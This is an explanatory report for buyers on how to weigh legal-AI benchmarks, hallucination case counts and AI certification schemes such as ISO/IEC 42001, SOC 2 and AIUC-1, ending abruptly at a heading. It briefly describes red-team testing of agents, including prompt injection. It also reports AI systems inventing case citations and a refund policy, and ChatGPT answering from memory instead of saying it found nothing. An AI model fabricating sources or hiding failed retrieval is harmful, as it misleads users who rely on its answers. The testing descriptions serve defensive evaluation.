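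The answers date from March to May 2024, and the researchers noticed that Lexis+ AI was already changing while they tested it. The underlying models have since changed too. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a GPT-6 model for legal work on 17 September, with 26 plugins from legal vendors, including one from Thomson Reuters. Yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still gives the 17% to 33% range as if it were current, and a rival's salesperson may well do the same. The figures show that vendors made claims in 2024 that they could not support, but not how often any product is wrong today. A vendor could rerun the 202 questions, but the researchers warned that fixing the particular errors they had published would not prove that the general problem was gone.

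### Vals AI's two studies

Vals published its first legal study in February 2025. It covered seven tasks: extracting data from documents, answering questions about them, summarising them, marking up contracts, analysing transcripts, building chronologies and searching EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, Harvey's assistant and Vecflow's Oliver took part. Vals's software compared their answers with reference answers. LexisNexis entered Lexis+ AI but withdrew it from everything in the published report, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

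Vals AI left legal research for a separate study, which it published in *VLAIR* in October 2025. Six large American law firms and others supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. Vals later dropped one question because of an error in its wording. In July 2025 it sent each question to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, with no follow-up. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions over two weeks and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI.

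At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. The AI products all scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers who wrote answers scored 69%. Counsel Stack came first on every criterion. The three legal products scored slightly higher overall than ChatGPT only because they cited better sources, averaging six points more on that criterion. They averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT.

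Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, with two for an answer that reached the right conclusion but had minor mistakes or gaps. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 20% of answers were wrong. The average could be 80% if four in five answers were perfect and the rest scored zero, or if every answer reached the right conclusion but three in five had a small flaw. The study doesn't report a hallucination rate, and a reader can't calculate one from the published scores.

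The accuracy figures also leave out questions that a product failed to answer. Counsel Stack failed to respond four times and Midpage three times for technical reasons. Alexi failed to find the right documents twice, and Midpage and ChatGPT each failed to find them eight times. In some of those cases ChatGPT answered from memory and earned partial credit, though many law firms would have preferred to be told that it hadn't found the documents.

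The comparison with lawyers also needs care. The products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, but Vals thinks the lawyers lost marks partly for being brief. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations, the lawyers gave a short answer and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. On a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California, the lawyers recognised that the terms came from securities law and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ran from 3% to 80%. The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero, which would matter more than the average to a firm that worries most about a disastrous answer.

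Products scored an average of 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one state, though ChatGPT's score did not fall. Vals told each product where to look, with instructions such as "Search federal case law", so the study did not fully test whether the products could find the right body of law themselves.

### What vendors' absence does to a ranking

The three largest legal research platforms are missing from the October results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part and gave no reason, while vLex agreed and then withdrew before publication, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. Vals's terms allow vendors to withdraw. Legal Cheek suggested that vendors may have stayed away because Vals asked each question without the follow-up prompts and workflows that their products rely on. This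 is a fair objection to the design, but none of the three companies is on record as having made it.

Letting vendors withdraw before publication can make the products look better as a group than they are. Suppose six vendors would score 80, 78, 76, 70, 66 and 62, and lawyers score 69. The products average 72, and two of them do worse than the lawyers. If the three lowest-scoring vendors withdraw, the published average rises to 78, every listed product beats the lawyers, and the vendor in last place can advertise a top-three finish.

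Luck further inflates published scores when vendors can withdraw after taking a test. Two equally good products might score 78 and 70 on the same 200 questions because of which questions came up. If the vendor with 70 withdraws and the vendor with 78 stays, the published score overstates its product's quality, and a second test would probably produce a lower one. A buyer should therefore discount scores from any test that allowed such withdrawals.

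A vendor's absence from a study does not prove that its product performs badly, though. A company that dominates its market has little to gain from being compared with ChatGPT, while a start-up gets publicity from it. Withdrawing after being tested is more suspicious than never entering. But a buyer choosing between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI learns nothing about either from the October study.

Vendors that stay in the test can also advertise that they took part. Alexi tells customers that many companies chose not to be tested that year, whereas it "did and excelled", and calls the result independent validation of its accuracy and reliability. Alexi deserves credit for taking part, but four points separated first place from last, and a general chatbot was as accurate as the legal products.

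Vals has kept publishing legal rankings in 2026, but they measure AI models without the search, documents and checks that a vendor adds, so they can't replace a new test of vendors' products. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated on 1 October, compares 149 models, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first at 88.56%. In November, Vals and NextLadder Ventures reported on 23 models that answered questions from people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* says that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referring people to local services.

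### A test of Jev

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) promptly and independently tested TypeSafe's claim that its Jev model does not hallucinate, using 5,314 passages from American court opinions. In each passage a court cites an earlier case, and Jev had to choose which of five holdings the court attributed to that case. Demir then added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

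Jev chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of those 1,670 passages, the lowest rate of any model in the test. The six ordinary language models did so in between 38% and 86%. A lawyer who relied on one of Jev's wrong answers would have a misgrounded citation, with a case attached to a holding that did not belong to it. Jev was also sometimes too cautious, answering "none of these" in 26.2% of the passages where the right holding was among the options.

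TypeSafe did better on its other aim, that Jev's probabilities should match how often it is right. In Demir's test, the two differed by an average of 5.6 points. That is close, although Demir notes that other evaluations found such models often overstate the probability of their top answer. The modest claim about probabilities would be more useful to a buyer than the bold one about hallucination.

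Demir points out that law is one of the best-documented fields for AI errors. Buyers of clinical note-taking software or customer-service agents will more often find tests of models on their own, such as AA-Omniscience, or vendor-built simulations, such as Salesforce's. Neither measures the product being offered, so these buyers are more likely to need their own test.

### Errors that reach the courts

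Evidence also comes from actual use. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations in legal filings had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the other side could not find them, the lawyers sent the court copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

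On 19 October the database had 2,203 cases, and Demir reports that in 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The true share is probably higher, because opposing lawyers and judges notice an invented case far more easily than a misrepresented one.

The pace seems to have slowed this year. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. He attributes this mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that he did not think there were that many cases, all things considered. His opinion carries some weight because he has built an automated citation checker, so he has no commercial reason to play the problem down.

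The latest figures will probably rise, because cases reach the database some time after the court decides them. On 17 May it held 1,455 cases. Judging by the quarterly counts, it now has about 1,630 from before that date, so the May version was missing roughly one in ten, most of them presumably recent. The figure of 117 is therefore still weak evidence of a decline. The drop from 462 to 435 is more reliable, but much smaller.

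Even a complete count would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. If courts caught 100 bad filings among 10,000 written with AI in one year and 150 among 30,000 the next, the count would rise by half while the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%. AI use is growing, at least among young lawyers. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

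The count also depends on which errors are noticed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally covers only matters in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that nobody spotted or that a lawyer corrected before filing. Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A fall in the count might mean better models, more careful lawyers, or judges writing about such errors less often.

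The main difficulty for enterprise software buyers is that most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) found that those caught were most often using chatbots. Professional products do turn up, as in October 2026, when a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. One such case shows only that the failure can happen. A vendor with no cases may have a better product or just fewer customers.

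### Whether newer models make fewer errors

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often general chatbots hallucinate case citations. They gave eight models the same 92 drafting tasks, which resembled filings that had got people into trouble. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the team looked up in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

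The share of citations that were fabricated fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check. If errors occur at random, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lowest rate and about a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

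These figures leave out misgrounding, so the full error rate was higher. They also stop at late 2025, before the GPT-6 models, and may not apply to products that check citations against a database. Charlotin's explanation for the fall in court cases could therefore still be right for 2026. For buyers, the figures show only that when a vendor moves a product to a newer model, some kinds of error can become more common, even if the new model is better at most things.

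### Judging someone else's test

Vendors will often answer hard questions by sending a third-party report. These are the things to check before relying on it.

- Who paid for the test, and who are the tester's customers and investors? Vals states that it has a customer relationship with at least one company in its October study. The venture capital firm a16z has invested in Vals, as a16z's *Investing in Vals* explains, and Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, lists it among the investors in Harvey, which Vals tested. Ties like these do not make a result wrong, but they are a reason to want the questions and grading rules in public.
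- How did the tester get access, and could vendors withdraw? Ask for the list of companies that the tester invited as well as the list of results.
- Which product and version did the tester use, and when? Look for the date of the answers instead of the date of the report. The Stanford journal article appeared about a year after the answers it describes.
- Who wrote the questions, had the vendors seen them, and do they look like yours? Stanford's questions were hard by design and the Vals ones came from law firms, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Both cover only American law.
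- Who graded the answers, and against what definition of an error? Good signs are graders who don't know which product they are marking, a second grader, and a published rate of agreement. Check too whether anyone compared the sources with the text. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A tool that says yes can cite a real and relevant rule that sets a 30-day limit. But the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so a grader who only confirmed that the rule exists would have passed the answer.

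## What AI certificates and audit reports examine

Vendors that have no independent test results often send a certificate instead. Most of the evidence behind a certificate concerns how the company works, and very little concerns how often its product is wrong. The table lists the schemes that AI software buyers are most likely to meet. Of these, only AIUC-1 always includes tests of the product. It covers AI agents, which are systems that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answer questions.

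| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Who examines | How often | What it shows about error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certification body | Full audit every three years, shorter audits in between | Nothing directly; the company sets its own targets |
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether a company's controls are well designed on one date | An accounting firm | Usually once, before a Type II | Nothing |
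| SOC 2 Type II | Whether those controls worked over a period of months | An accounting firm | Usually every year | Nothing, unless the company adds controls on AI errors |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The vendor's own answers to a questionnaire | The vendor | When the vendor renews it | Nothing |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | The questionnaire, plus an ISO/IEC 42001 audit | A scoring tool and a certification body | Follows the ISO audits | Nothing directly |
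| AIUC-1 | Policies, safeguards and how one agent behaves under attack | An audit firm and the scheme's owner, AIUC | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Test results go in a report to the vendor, with no published maximum |

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, requires a company to set out how it will manage the risks of its AI work, follow its plan, check the results and correct what goes wrong. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, including controls for impact assessments, data management and the life cycle of an AI system. In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025) describes the audit from the auditor's side. Sigman works for Schellman, an American firm that sells these audits, so the article is more reliable on the audit's procedure than on its value.

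1. In Stage 1, the auditor reads the company's policies and documents to judge whether it is ready for the full audit. This typically takes a day or two.
2. In Stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches how they work and collects evidence that they follow the documented processes. This typically takes one to three weeks.
3. The company corrects any nonconformities, which are the places where it falls short of the standard. The certifier then issues a certificate that lasts three years.
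4. The auditor returns for a shorter surveillance audit in each of the next two years and looks at only a sample of the Annex A controls. After that the company needs another full audit to keep its certificate.

The company's choices determine how much the certificate covers. It states whether it develops, provides or merely uses AI, and picks the products, services or processes to certify. It also writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls that apply to it and gives the reasons. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, say that the certified scope names the AI systems it includes. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, a group that works on quality standards for AI, the certified organisation can be a single department of a larger company, and even a new business that is not yet fully operational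 may qualify.

These audits don't limit how many wrong answers a system may give. Suppose one vendor aims for at most 1 wrong answer in 100 and another for at most 10. If both measure their results, record them and act when they miss the target, both can pass the audit, and their certificates will look the same.

A buyer can still use the certificate as a basis for requesting test results. One of the Annex A controls calls for a company to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems and what criteria it uses. A vendor that has applied this control should have a test plan and some results on file. The buyer can ask for the criteria, the latest results and the name of the product they apply to.

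A three-year certificate can also outlast several versions of the product. AIQI notes that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it or changes the underlying technology. It also says standards bodies are drafting documents on AI metrics, including ways to detect hallucinations, so certifiers may one day have a common measure.

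### The chain of accreditation

ISO, the international standards organisation, writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. When a vendor calls itself "ISO-certified", another company issued the certificate, and the buyer has to decide whether that company is competent. Accreditation is meant to help with that decision. An accreditation body reviews a certifier's procedures and its auditors' skills, and sends people to watch it conduct a real audit. Sigman reports that it repeats this review every year. Most countries have one main accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or Accredia in Italy. ANAB is the best known in the United States.

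The accreditation body judges certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for anyone who certifies management systems. In July 2025 ISO published an addition for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets further rules, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Both standards apply to certifiers, so a software vendor that advertises certification to ISO/IEC 42006 is citing the wrong standard.

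A certifier can issue certificates without accreditation. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first certified against ISO/IEC 42001 before ISO had published the final draft. Accreditation for the standard is quite new. In September 2025, UKAS reported that the first seven certifiers were close to completing accreditation and that 12 more had applied. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the UKAS mark and a date from early 2025 would therefore need an explanation.

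A buyer can check each link in a few minutes.

- From the vendor to the certifier: look up the certificate number in the certifier's online directory, or email the certifier and ask whether the certificate is still valid. Certifiers can suspend or withdraw one, and the copy on the vendor's website may stay there.
- From the certifier to the accreditation body: find the certifier on the accreditation body's website and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001, the older and far more common standard for information security, does not carry over.
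- The accreditation body itself: check that it is the recognised one for its country. The certificate should carry its mark. Some certifiers hold several accreditations. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, lists ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA for ISO/IEC 42001.

According to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), Accredia's accreditation of the company covers its competence, impartiality and processes as a certifier. The accreditation body never examines the vendor's software.

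### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an attestation in which an accounting firm evaluates a company's controls, the routines it uses to prevent or catch problems. The firm judges them against the Trust Services Criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to include the others.

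In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. If the company requires a manager to approve every software change, the accountant might pick 25 changes from the year and find two that no manager approved. The report lists those two as exceptions, usually with the company's reply. The overall opinion can still be favourable, so a buyer has to read the test results as well as the opinion letter.

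SOC 2 has no criteria written for AI, but Sigman points out that a company can still add AI controls to its SOC 2 examination because some of the categories are related. The closest is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even there, the accountant would normally test whether the company's own controls worked, such as whether staff reviewed the answers that the software flagged. The examination doesn't include checking a sample of answers to see how many are wrong.

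SOC 2 is more useful for claims about data. Thomson Reuters's definition of "fiduciary-grade" includes a promise not to use confidential data to train other companies' models. A Type II report that includes confidentiality and describes a control over training data would be decent evidence for such a promise, but no evidence for the same vendor's accuracy figure. The report's reliability also depends on the firm that signed it. The allegations against Delve, a start-up that helps companies through such audits, have made this concern more pressing.

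### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation, runs a public register called STAR in which suppliers describe their security practices. At Level 1 of the AI version, the vendor fills in a yes-or-no questionnaire based on the CSA's AI Controls Matrix, a list of security controls for AI products. Nobody outside the company has to check the answers. For Level 2, according to Manimbo and Sigman, the vendor combines ISO/IEC 42001 certification with the questionnaire and a score from Valid-AI-ted, the CSA's automated tool for grading the answers.

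Buyers can start with the register because it is free to read. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for ElevenLabs* (2025) covers a company that sells AI voices and voice agents that answer telephone calls. The listing has four entries: a general cloud self-assessment, an AI self-assessment, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. The first three are dated 23 September 2026, and the AIUC-1 entry is dated 21 January 2026. ElevenLabs wrote the two self-assessments itself, so the entries are not four independent endorsements. The listing describes each scheme in general terms and gives no error rates or test results.

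### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is named after the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that announced its plans in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to build insurance, audit and certification for AI agents. The scheme deserves more attention than the others because it combines a document audit with tests of the agent itself.

The version of the standard that AIUC released on 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six groups, which AIUC calls domains:

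- Data and privacy (8 requirements) covers leaks of personal data, trade secrets and passwords.
- Security (10) covers attacks on the agent and actions beyond its authority.
- Safety (12) covers harmful answers and answers on subjects outside the agent's job.
- Reliability (4) covers hallucinations and unsafe tool calls, the commands through which an agent operates other software.
- Accountability (15) covers logs, plans for failures and checks on suppliers.
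- Society (2) covers misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

The requirements have 130 more detailed controls under them. Limebear says in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article on ElevenLabs's website, that half are mandatory and half are optional. Which controls apply depends on what the agent does, so a voice agent faces some tests that a coding agent does not.

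#### What it requires on hallucination

Three of the 51 requirements explicitly address hallucination. D001 requires the vendor to use safeguards such as fact-checking, citations for factual claims or a flag on uncertain answers. D002 requires it to have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months. E003 requires a written plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss, including who is responsible and how the company will notify the people affected.

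AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which reproduces the whole list, sets no maximum rate of hallucination in any of the three. D002 does not define a hallucination, and it leaves the scope and method of the tests to be settled case by case. A vendor whose agent invented an answer in one test out of 20 could therefore satisfy D002 by recording the result and working on a fix. AIUC may well apply a stricter standard when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but the requirements do not include one.

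The same requirement does produce a document that buyers should want. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a third-party copy of D002, auditors expect a report that covers the categories of risk tested, the method, the findings, and what the vendor has fixed and when. Buyers can ask for this report by its number, D002.1. It should tell them more about error rates than the certificate and the badge together.

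#### Who tests and who audits

Descriptions of the scheme differ on who does what, so this report follows AIUC's own account. Audit firms accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, also says it sends its audit report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. BSI conducts what it calls the Operational Controls Audit, which covers policies and processes.

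Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, breaks the work into four steps that typically take four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC and the vendor compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and list the gaps.
2. AIUC works with the vendor to close the gaps, which can mean rewriting policies or adding technical safeguards.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios based on real incidents. It looks for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful answers, and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.
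4. An auditor assesses the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.

In the second step, the scheme owner helps the vendor prepare for an examination that the owner will partly conduct. Accredited ISO certifiers may not do this, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars them from advising a company on the management system they will certify.

In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, AIUC co-founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani described how they choose the tests. AIUC keeps a database of incidents, such as the Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy, and adds failures that researchers have produced in experiments. It then tries to make the agent fail in the same ways. Kvist said the report describes the vendor's safeguards and the test results, and the customer makes the decision. The vendor pays a yearly fee, which the founders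 said is in the five or six figures. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had invested in the company.

Labenz asked how AIUC knows when it has tested enough, and cited research in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they tried. Kvist said there was no single answer. AIUC runs a few rounds of tests at each audit, and how far it goes depends on cost and on how much assurance the market wants. This is probably true of most security testing, but it means the number of tests reflects a commercial judgement. Vendors may also have fixed the failures from early rounds before the last one.

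#### The quarterly refresh

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. Every quarter during that time, AIUC retests the agent and may revise the standard. A January 2026 revision changed existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, and another release followed in July, so a buyer should ask which release the auditor used.

Quarterly testing is the scheme's biggest advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, because AI products change all the time. However, a product can still get worse between tests. Requirement E004 requires the vendor to list the changes that need formal approval, and gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example. If an agent's share of correct answers fell from 97% to 90%, the drop would be within that 10%, but the agent would make more than three times as many errors. A change of model would need approval under E004 whatever its effect, but a series of small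 adjustments might not.

It is also unclear what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) found no published procedure or grace period for such failures. Mindgard sells AI security testing and would like vendors to test more often, but the gap is real. A buyer who relies on the certificate can ask the vendor to promise to report a failed test.

#### 5,835 tests at ElevenLabs

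ElevenLabs, the first voice AI company to obtain the certificate, announced that its agents "underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, confirming their robustness". The announcement does not give the number of tests they passed.

The announcement's wording would be accurate whether the agents failed 1% of the tests (58) or 5% (292). The announcement also doesn't give the number of tests in each category. An even split of the 5,835 tests would be about 417 per category, but hallucination may have had many more or far fewer. Limebear writes that the scheme produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, so the figures exist, and ElevenLabs could publish them or show them to a customer.

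The total can also be misleading. Mindgard explains that the scheme's 5,000-odd scenarios include many versions of the same attack, such as one trick tried in several languages, so they cover far fewer than 5,000 kinds of failure. Because the tests are designed to make the agent fail, their failure rate would not be the error rate that ordinary callers experience, which might be much lower. An everyday question about opening hours might also expose a mistake that the attacks did not test for.

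Buyers who build their own agent on a certified platform may still have certification requirements to meet. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. That leaves at least a quarter, presumably including those that depend on the customer's own policies, data and settings. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, obtained a separate certificate for its voice agent. Limebear reports that this took four weeks and that configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering time.

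AIUC takes the same view. On 22 July 2026, it wrote to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use of the AI is properly set up and controlled at the institution that buys it. Kvist has also said that AIUC was experimenting with certificates for a single deployment at a single customer. Such a certificate would come much closer to covering what a bank needs to know before it puts an agent in charge of refunds.

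#### Zeltser's reservations and AIUC's reply

Lenny Zeltser raises three concerns about the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested the controls.

His first concern is scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. AIUC has since suggested a definition to the Financial Stability Board, roughly a system that pursues a goal set by someone else and chooses its own actions with some autonomy. But even with a definition, a vendor with six agents could submit only its best one. A buyer needs the name of the agent that AIUC tested, along with its tools, model version and data sources.

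He also worries that the vendor chooses the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and a reputation for being quick and easy helps them win it. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 share this weakness, but an outside body supervises their auditors. AIUC owns the AIUC-1 scheme and supervises its auditors itself, with no accreditor above it.

Zeltser considers the third concern the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that companies can buy once certified. He compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and issued many ratings that proved far too high. He also cites Zack Korman, a security researcher who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

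AIUC's founders answer that the insurance corrects the incentive. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that Moody's had no "financial skin in the game" when its ratings failed, while AIUC loses money if agents it certified cause losses. He pointed to the UL mark on electrical goods, which grew out of testing that insurers funded because they were paying for fire damage.

The reply has some force, but how much depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, relying on media reports, says that a licensed insurance company carries the risk and AIUC earns a commission, part of which may be larger when there are fewer claims. If that is right, AIUC would lose some income after a run of bad certificates, but the insurer would bear most of the cost. The incentive also covers only harm that leads to a claim. For example, a support agent that gives slightly wrong answers every day would annoy customers without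 costing the insurer anything.

In its letter to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance and said that certificates should never substitute for an institution's own judgement. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create false confidence. A buyer could fairly apply that warning to AIUC-1, for which one company currently runs all the tests.

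### How to read a certificate

Checking a certificate properly takes about half an hour, most of it spent obtaining the full document rather than the logo on the vendor's website. These steps work for any of the schemes.

1. Work out what kind of document it is. "Certified" should mean that an outside body issued a certificate. "Aligned with", "compliant with" or "designed to meet" usually means that the vendor compared itself with a standard and was satisfied. Sometimes alignment is all that a vendor could honestly claim. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is guidance, and nobody issues official certificates for it. "SOC 2 certified" is a common slip, because SOC 2 is an accountant's opinion. It says little about the vendor's honesty, but the buyer should still ask for the report.

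2. Read the scope statement. It may be a single sentence, such as: "The AI management system for the development and provision of the Support Assistant, Dublin office, in accordance with the Statement of Applicability of 3 March 2026." This would not cover the vendor's research tool, or a support assistant that a team in another city develops. If the scope refers only to "AI services", ask for the Statement of Applicability and a list of the systems included.

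3. Look for the product you are buying. Vendors rename products and launch new ones under old names, so check the version as well. For AIUC-1, Zeltser advises asking about the model version, the tools and the data flows, and warns that a phrase such as "the agent" without those details probably won't cover what the buyer will actually use.

4. Check the dates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should show when it expires, and the vendor should be able to confirm that it has passed its latest surveillance audit. A Type II report covers a period that has already ended, and a report on 2025 says nothing about a feature launched in 2026. An AIUC-1 certificate needs a recent quarterly test behind it. If ElevenLabs's certificate dates from its January entry in the STAR register, it should have had three more rounds of tests by the end of October, and a buyer in December could ask for the latest one.

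5. Read the exceptions. In a SOC 2 report they appear beside the tests of each control. An ISO audit report lists nonconformities, and an AIUC-1 report should show failed tests and what the vendor did about them. Two or three exceptions with a sensible explanation are normal. A report with none at all may reflect an excellent company or an auditor who didn't look very hard.

6. Identify the auditor. Follow the chain of accreditation for an ISO certificate. For a SOC 2 report, check that the accounting firm holds a licence and ask for its latest peer review, in which another firm inspects its work. For AIUC-1, find out which firm did the audit, and remember that AIUC ran the tests.

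7. Match the document to the claim. Write the marketing claim at the top of a page and list underneath it what the examiner actually did. If the claim is that a product rarely hallucinates, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a Type II report and a STAR self-assessment would usually leave the list empty. An AIUC-1 report might add a useful line, provided that it includes the hallucination results.

Parts of an AIUC-1 certificate can also rest on paperwork. Zeltser recommends looking closely at the Safety and Society domains, where he says documentation alone can satisfy some requirements. Under both Society requirements, the vendor must "implement or document" guardrails, which supports his claim. The Safety domain is stronger than he suggests, because three of its requirements call for outside tests every quarter.

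A vendor may refuse to send the full report, saying it contains security details. This is a reasonable concern, but vendors routinely share SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement, so the buyer can offer to sign one. If the vendor still won't share its hallucination results, the buyer can ask how many tests were run, how many the product failed, and how many of those failures were still open at the last audit.

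## Evidence on how reliable certificates and audits are

Reading a certificate carefully helps only if the auditor did the work behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that auditors had signed hundreds of SOC 2 reports without doing that work. The allegation is unresolved, but studies of paid third-party checks in other fields have found mixed results.

### The Delve affair

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for audits against SOC 2 and other standards. Its main selling point was speed. In late December 2025, several hundred of its customers received an email saying that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to anyone on the web. Someone who worked for one of those customers went through the files with people from other customers, then published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) under a pseudonym, accusing the company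 of writing auditors' conclusions itself and finding firms that would sign them.

DeepDelver found the same clumsy sentence about software that scans devices in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files. The sentence was in the section where a company describes its own security. This shows that the reports shared a template, but it doesn't by itself show that the audits were fake, because companies often borrow standard wording to describe themselves.

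The auditors' part of the reports is harder to explain, because some drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's overall opinion before the customers had filled in their company description, diagram or signature. Somebody had also typed "g" into nearly every field of one row of the spreadsheet, apparently as a trial, and the matching draft included an independent auditor's report on the company "g".

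Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II reports, which cover a period of months. All 259 said that the auditor could not test the control on security incidents because no incidents had been reported, and all 259 left the same word out of that sentence. They also said that no customer had left and that no key staff had changed roles. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for the three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 600,000.

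Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the central charge. It says that Delve is an automation platform that does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports. It also says that reports naturally overlap because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls, and that the board minutes and policies Delve supplies are templates for customers to edit.

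This is a fair answer to the point about shared wording, but it doesn't explain why a draft would contain test results before the customer had described its systems. Delve could still be right if the auditors replaced those results with their own before signing. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of a few customers and found the text unchanged except for a digital signature, but did not publish that comparison for all 494.

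DeepDelver is not a neutral source. The writer's employer was unhappy with Delve and, by DeepDelver's own account, adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and stayed quiet when its customers received false answers. DeepDelver's claims about what individuals knew and who really owns the audit firms are inferences from public records. The claims about wording are stronger because DeepDelver published the files and anyone can repeat the searches. Blake Oliver, an accountant who wrote about the case, said he had not verified the allegations but they were specific enough to take seriously (Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*).

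### What has happened since

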